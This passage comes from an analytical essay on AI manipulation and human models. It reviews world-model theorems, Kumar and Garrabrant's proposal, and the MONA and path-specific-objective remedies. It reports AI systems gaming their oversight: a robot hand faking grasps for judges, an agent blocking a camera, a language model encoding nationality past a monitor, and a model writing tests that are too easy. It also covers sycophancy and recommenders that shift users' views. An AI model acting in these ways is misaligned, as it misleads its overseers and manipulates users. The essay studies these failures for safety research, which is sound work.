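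The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as carrying an umbrella. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proofs and expect the result can be extended. But the current proof excludes manipulation, because a misleading button works by changing what a visitor believes.

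In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let actions change the environment and vary the agent's goals instead. A goal can be a sequence of many steps or a choice between such sequences. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Their proof uses bets. Imagine an agent that runs the shop and can pursue any goal its owner names. The owner offers a choice: press the left key and then show "Continue" 100 times with at most k clicks, or press the right key and then get more than k clicks. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it goes left when k is 11 or more and right when k is 10 or less, the owner can infer a click rate of about 11%. For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, the error of such an estimate is at most

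√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here δ is the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent may lose. With p = 11% and δ = 10%, the error is at most 4.7 percentage points for 101 steps and 1.5 points for 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

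By contrast, the same paper proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

A headline test is a case of this kind, with one goal and a single step per showing. The same headline would win whether the click rates were 1.4% and 1.3% or 14% and 13%. The program's counts record the rates, but only for headlines it has shown. The program also doesn't have to handle a new audience, so neither theorem implies that it has a model of readers.

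The robot hand took many steps to reach its position, but it pursued only one goal from one camera angle. If it could move any object to any place on request, the 2025 theorem would suggest that it had learned how objects move. The theorem would suggest that it had learned how the judges react only if it could produce many different reactions in them on request, such as first convincing them, then making them doubt what they saw.

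A general assistant that could bring about any series of reactions its operator named would come much closer to the theorem's conditions. People still don't fit the theorem well, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent sees everything and extends the result to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

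Even then, the model might not include beliefs. If the states describe only what people say and click, an agent could satisfy the 2025 theorem by predicting what they will say and click next. The 2024 theorem covers hidden variables that affect the score, so extending it to manipulation might bring in beliefs. The extension would apply only to agents that still chose well after someone had changed people's beliefs by other means. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

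### Cuckoos, orchids and reasons that nobody represents

Evolution has produced effective deception with much less than this. A common cuckoo hatches in another species' nest, often a reed warbler's. While still blind and naked, it pushes the host's eggs or chicks over the edge. Later it begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and its foster parents feed it accordingly. Some orchids give off a scent very similar to the one a female bee or wasp uses to attract mates. Males that try to mate with the flower carry away its pollen.

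The cuckoo chick has had no chance to study warblers, and the orchid has no brain. Orchids whose scent happened to attract slightly more males left more offspring, so over many generations the scent became better at attracting them. This is the same loop as in the shop, with mutations as the variants and reproduction in place of clicks.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a design although nothing in the organism represents it. The orchid's scent works because males fly towards females that smell this way. Neither the orchid nor natural selection represented this reason, and biologists were the first to put it into words. If a random generator had produced the word "Continue", the reason it beat the other texts would have been free-floating until an analyst looked at the page. At Amazon, by contrast, staff had written down why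 some shoppers joined by mistake.

The flower's scent still contains information about the victim. A chemist who had never seen the bee could analyse the scent and make a good guess at the female's. But the information is narrow. The chemist couldn't learn from it what would frighten a male away, or how he would respond to a blue flower. If the bees began to prefer a different scent, each orchid would go on producing the old one, and only further generations of selection could change it. On the scale of modelling, the orchid has a stored winner, though an exceptionally good one.

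Evolution gives a clear example of exploitation in which the exploiter has no model of its target's mind. It is weaker evidence about how easily a company could do the same, because natural selection has tested enormous numbers of plants over a very long time.

### Mutual information

Information theory offers a way to measure how much the chemist could learn. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

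I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Suppose half of all shops have hurried customers and half have careful ones. If "Continue" always wins the click tests in the hurried shops and "Try membership" always wins in the careful ones, the winning text reveals which type of customer a shop has, which is one bit of information. If the winning text matches the customer type only 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits. If "Continue" wins everywhere, it provides zero bits, because the text is the same for both types.

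In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information to explain why human models make a system harder to check. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport, and people who judge its designs. If the system has learned a lot about human judgement, its outputs have more mutual information with the judges' verdicts, and a design may look good because it suits the way people judge designs. The judges' approval is better evidence that a design is good if the system knows about transport and little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the system will get some information about people anyway, since even abstract puzzles contain some about the people who wrote them.

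By this measure, a stored winner can contain information about people, but so can a doorway. Someone who measured doorways around the world could learn something about how tall people are, but nobody would say that a doorway models its users. Garrabrant later acknowledged this kind of problem when responding to the objection that mutual information was too low a bar. He said he had not meant it as the test of whether a system models humans. He thinks the right test would have something in common with mutual information, but that researchers may not have invented the concept yet.

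The figure of one bit depends on which shops we compare, and nobody knows how to calculate the exact value for a large neural network. The number of bits also measures only the amount of information. A million stored headlines might contain more bits about readers than a short theory of curiosity, but the theory would be more useful for writing a new kind of headline.

### Which disagreements change a prediction

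Whether a tally of clicks counts as a "model" is a disagreement about words, because people on both sides expect the program to keep showing "Continue" until another text beats it. Whether an orchid "knows" anything about bees is also a disagreement about words. Researchers' usage doesn't settle the question either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

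Other disagreements lead to different predictions. If a recommender holds only a list of successful posts, it should fail when its operator asks it to calm people down instead of keeping them on the app. If it has learned how people's moods change in response to what they see, the operator may be able to redirect it with little new data. The two kinds of system should also differ in long deceptions, which a blind search can rarely find. A system that can accurately predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried could plan a six-month fraud without first practising on hundreds of victims.

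Chatbots trained on ratings are the most important disputed case. Suppose a user says she hates flattery and wants to hear what is wrong with her essay. A chatbot that has only learned that compliments earn approval would probably keep complimenting her, while one that represents what she wants would probably criticize the essay, or perhaps flatter her more subtly by praising her honesty. The models that Williams and colleagues trained treated a vulnerable minority of simulated users differently, so they had at least learned to tell users apart.

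Researchers could also look inside the chatbot. Richens and Everitt describe other researchers' work on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match. An equivalent experiment on a chatbot would look for a representation of what the user believes and alter it without changing the conversation. If the chatbot then told the user whatever suited the altered belief, it would be using a model of her beliefs. If its replies stayed the same, its flattery would probably depend on something simpler.

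## What the cases imply for AI built without models of humans

Chatbots learn from text that people wrote, so they probably learn a good deal about human weaknesses before anyone rates a reply. In their essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant wanted researchers to try building advanced AI that knows little about people. They argued that such AI would be easier to check and would fail less badly.

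### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want after careful thought from the ways they judge it in practice, such as looking at a plan and approving it. In their analogy, a student's exam mark is good evidence that she knows the subject if she studied the subject itself. It is weaker evidence if she studied only past papers, and the higher her mark, the weaker the evidence. A system that models human judgement resembles the student who studied past papers, because the people who check its work will use that same judgement.

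Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors, such as accidentally reversing the sign of a system's objective so that it minimizes what it should maximize. With this error, a system built to solve puzzles would fail at puzzles, but one built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them. They expect a good psychological model to make manipulation much easier, because it would help a faulty system infer which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Their more speculative concerns include that a detailed simulation of a person could suffer.

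Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without describing what people want, and that systems that model people may perform better than those that don't. They suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, but they don't claim that their arguments settle the matter.

### Which premise the cases defeat

A stronger argument than theirs would go like this:

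1. A system needs knowledge of people to manipulate them.
2. A system without human models lacks this knowledge.
3. Therefore, a system without human models can't manipulate people.

If "knowledge" means a representation of people's beliefs or weaknesses, the cases are counterexamples to the first premise. The robot hand fooled its judges without any variable for what they could see, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarized its users using six counts of articles and clicks.

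Someone could defend the first premise by counting any information about what works on people as knowledge. That makes the premise almost true by definition, since a search has to get this information from somewhere. But the second premise then fails for any system that receives human responses, because the responses supply the information. A developer could also count a learned predictor of approval as a human model, as Kumar and Garrabrant do. By that standard, the robot hand's training already used a human model, so the case doesn't show that a system Kumar and Garrabrant would accept can fool people. It does show that removing explicit psychology is not enough if people's approval still guides the search.

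Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that modelling humans makes manipulation "easier", not that manipulation is impossible without it, and the cases are compatible with that. A psychological model would probably help most with a long fraud, which blind search can rarely find. It may help much less with quick, repeated choices. In the two-option game, an adversary trained on a learned predictor did about as well as a program designed around people's preference for patterns.

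### How much an auditor's verdicts can steer

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that a system without human models can end up fooling people through outer-loop optimization, as engineers revise it each time the auditors reject it. They reply that this pressure is weaker than in-loop optimization, which uses human judgement more often.

Counting bits is one way to test the reply. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, so twenty verdicts can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different patterns. If the engineers' revisions depended only on the verdicts, the process could single out at most one design in about a million, and only if every verdict halved the remaining possibilities. Engineers who stop at the first acceptance get much less information, at most about 4.4 bits, because only 21 histories are possible (an acceptance after 0 to 19 rejections, or 20 rejections).

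In-loop training can use far more information. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons. If each carried one bit, together they could single out one behaviour from about 10²⁷¹. Millions of responses could carry millions of bits, although many systems waste most of them. An average Upworthy test used about 16,600 showings to choose among four or five packages, and that choice carries little more than two bits. More responses make a search's choices more reliable, but how far it can narrow the possibilities also depends on how many choices it makes.

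The reply is therefore sound for exploits that are extremely rare among the candidates, such as a precise pattern of pixels. It is much weaker for common ones. Suppose that engineers draw designs at random and that no good design turns up first. The chance that the auditors meet at least one convincing fake is:

| Share of designs that are convincing fakes | 20 audits | 1,000 audits | 1 million audits |
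|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |

The invented streaming service adopted a new screen only four times, yet the share of its remaining members who had stayed by mistake rose from 14% to 63%. Its staff proposed plausible screens, so the service didn't have to test many bad ones. OpenAI's flattering update needed only one favourable A/B test, because the users who tried it liked the flattery.

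The ratio of convincing fakes to good designs matters most. Suppose 2% of designs are good, 6% are convincing fakes and the auditors reject the rest. An accepted design then has a 75% chance of being a fake, however many rounds there are. But the chance that the auditors approve a fake rises from 6% with one audit to 61% with up to twenty, because the engineers keep trying until something passes.

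A 2025 essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses similar reasoning to defend using tests only to accept or reject AI systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. If 90% of the aligned systems and 10% of the others pass a test, 90 of each kind pass. A developer who trains systems at random and keeps the first one that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains a system to pass the test, and faults are easy to hide from it, the chance probably stays near the original 10%, because training changes a faulty system until the test no longer catches it instead of discarding it.

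The example assumes a fairly good test and a reasonable supply of aligned systems. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a system is aligned to only about 2%. According to the essay, developers also normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, which makes the process less like random drawing. Several independent tests help a lot. In the example with 1,000 systems, 81 aligned systems and 9 others would pass a second test of the same quality, so 90% of the remaining systems would be aligned.

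Kumar and Garrabrant's reply therefore fails when convincing fakes are more common than good designs, or when a company runs so many audits that even rare fakes turn up. It also fails when auditors explain their verdicts. A page of comments can carry more than a thousand bits of information, and engineers who follow it may fix only the faults that the auditors can see. But without explanations, engineers would find it much harder to repair a design that is bad but not deceptive.

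### Detecting thoughts about people

In a conversation published in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant gave another reason to avoid human models, which he had come to consider the strongest. After years of work, researchers might be able to inspect a very capable system just well enough to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He saw no hope of telling whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative thinking.

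This is a good argument about manipulation that a system plans, but it gives little reason to expect protection from exploits that a search finds by trial and error. The robot hand's policy moved the hand to positions that had earned high rewards, and it may have contained no thought about people for a detector to find. If so, an accurate detector would have reported nothing while the judges went on approving fake grasps.

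Researchers could look for unusual causes of an AI system's results instead of thoughts the system isn't supposed to have. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on this approach. Normally, an AI system predicts that its sensors will show a coherent scene because the world is coherent. If someone has tampered with the sensors, the scene looks coherent because someone designed it to. ARC hopes to detect when a different mechanism produces the good-looking result.

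The robot hand has two such mechanisms. A real grasp looks like a grasp because the fingers have closed around the object, and a fake one does because the hand and the object overlap on a flat screen. Detecting this difference wouldn't require finding any thoughts about the judges. But ARC's idea applies to systems that predict what their sensors will show, and the hand's reward predictor produced only a score. The predictor's internal workings might have looked the same for both kinds of grasp.

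### Whether the task or the feedback matters more

Shah doubted that AI without human models could do enough useful work. A system needs some information about what people want before it can do something they like. If it can't learn from people how to reason, it may have to go through something like evolution, which would be slow and could produce reasoning that nobody understands. He thought an approach with close human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

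Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different kinds of risk, and he couldn't tell which was worse. He thought researchers had neglected his approach, but he didn't claim it would probably succeed. Programs can already learn the board game Go by playing against themselves, and Shah himself mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of good scientific work by AI. Garrabrant suggested that a system limited to science might develop something as valuable as brain-scanning technology.

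Shah also expected the approach to become more dangerous as systems became more capable. A very intelligent system with goals of its own would have reasons to learn about the people around it, and might do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever, but saw it as a way to get through an early period more safely.

They also disagreed about where human models come from. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people provide the feedback. He would encourage developers to use AI for physics and engineering more than for sales and marketing. Garrabrant replied that people who supervise how a system reasons, as well as its results, inevitably give it information about themselves. Shah accepted this for scientific tasks. As a rough illustration, he guessed that such supervision might multiply the information about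 people in a physics system by ten but increase it by only 1% in a sales system.

The robot hand shows that giving a system a physical task isn't enough to keep it from learning to fool people. The hand was trained to grasp an object, and fooling people could earn it reward only because people supplied the feedback. If the simulator had measured whether the fingers held the object, putting the hand in front of the camera would have earned nothing. This doesn't refute Shah's claim about how much a system models people, since the hand's training may have involved very little such modelling. But a system can model people very little and still find this kind of exploit.

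### Changing what the search measures

Kumar and Garrabrant's approach is meant to keep a system from having the knowledge that manipulation requires. Other remedies are meant to remove the reward for manipulation, so they are better suited to exploits found by search.

The simplest safeguard is to stop optimizing for human responses, or to limit how many the system receives. A program that never receives clicks can't select for them. But this protection is incomplete, because the search that altered the photographs used a surrogate instead of viewers' responses. Withholding responses also removes the easiest way to learn whether a product is any good.

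Rationing can make matters worse, because only large effects can be detected in small samples. With a limit of 1,000 visitors per text, the invented shop could still discover "Continue", but it would miss a 10% improvement on "Try membership", which takes about 34,000 visitors per text to detect. Rationing works better against a search that needs many small steps, such as one that adjusts an image pixel by pixel.

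There is better evidence for using independent measurements. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 experiment, for example, wrong-drawer failures barely changed when the reward came from the simulator's own record instead of a visual judge. Informed consent is harder to measure than the state of a simulated drawer, but a company could use records such as refund requests, or whether people use a subscription after apparently deciding to keep it. These records arrive late and cost money to collect, and if the company optimizes for them too, the search may find ways to exploit them.

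It therefore makes sense to keep some measurements out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on accept-or-reject tests, argues that some imperfect measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. How well a developer can check the trained system depends on which measures they left out. However, the system can't learn from a measure held in reserve, even if it is the best one available.

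Using new evaluators is another possible check, but only if they don't share the weakness that the system learned to exploit in the old ones. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was only slightly less successful against new people than against the network it had trained on. New judges of the robot hand would have needed a second camera to see the gap between the fingers and the object.

### Rewarding only the next step

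Short-horizon training removes the reward for setting up an exploit that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a version called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Shah is one of its authors. Instead of the total of present and future rewards, MONA maximizes

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks that each step is a good idea. The overseer must not base r_A on what the action actually led to.

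One experiment in the MONA paper resembles the robot hand. A program moves around a grid with two boxes and is supposed to push one of them into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. Each box in the hole adds one point, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended solution takes 10 moves, it scores 0.90. If the program instead blocks the camera's view with one box and then pushes both boxes in, it scores 1.70 for a 30-move solution. The program learned to block the camera when it was trained to maximise reward over enough future moves. With MONA it didn't, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer's estimates favoured the intended solution.

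Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. In one task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which passed the information on without alerting a monitor. In one example, the model described an English applicant's small surplus as a cause for concern, but not a Welsh applicant's identical surplus. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

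In another task, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but did better on hidden ones.

These results are useful, but they don't cover the exploits in most of the cases. MONA can't prevent an exploit that succeeds in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The "Continue" button also works in one step. The robot hand probably belongs in the same group, since each small move towards the fake grasp could earn a higher predicted reward. MONA also leaves a system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its next action will be.

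MONA's success also depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's estimates. When the researchers based those estimates on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the loan model went back to encoding nationality. This makes MONA hard to combine with a 2025 proposal by Liang and co-authors to reduce sycophancy by showing evaluators simulated consequences of an AI's advice. Seeing the consequences may help people recognize flattery, but it could again reward a system for influencing those consequences over several steps.

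The main drawback of MONA is weaker performance, because a system trained with it won't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see why the plan is good. Its developers think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. Selection among short-sighted programs can also bring back the long-term incentive that a short horizon removes, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

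### Giving no credit for changing people

A system can also look far ahead without receiving credit for changing its users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines a "delicate state" as something that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, such as a person's political views. The paper's method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action.

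In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. Under the new objective, the robot calculates its score as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

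The same change would remove the reward for provocation in the invented feed. If the calculation leaves out any change in the user, a provocative item only loses clicks, so the ordinary item scores higher.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger's team. Readers' interests changed more slowly than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But the interests still drifted because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the reward for changing people doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect.

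Carroll and colleagues penalize those side effects as well. In their simulation, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but raised the sum of the three scores (based on current tastes, initial tastes and tastes under random recommendations) from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalty raised the sum less for a short-sighted recommender, from 9.69 to 12.90. On a real platform, the penalty might also discourage harmless changes, such as a new love of chess.

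Both methods require designers to identify in advance what the system shouldn't change. This is feasible for political views, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have anticipated that a robot would exploit the judges' depth perception. The designers must also estimate how people would have developed if the system had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal the effects their method needs over more than one step, so it relies on assumptions about cause and effect.

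These remedies conflict with Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal because they need such estimates, and a good estimate requires a model of people. Errors in that model also matter. Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders on users simulated by a learned model, one without the penalty and one with it. Without the penalty, the estimated sum of the three scores was 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure 15.52. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the one that manipulated its users was far too high.
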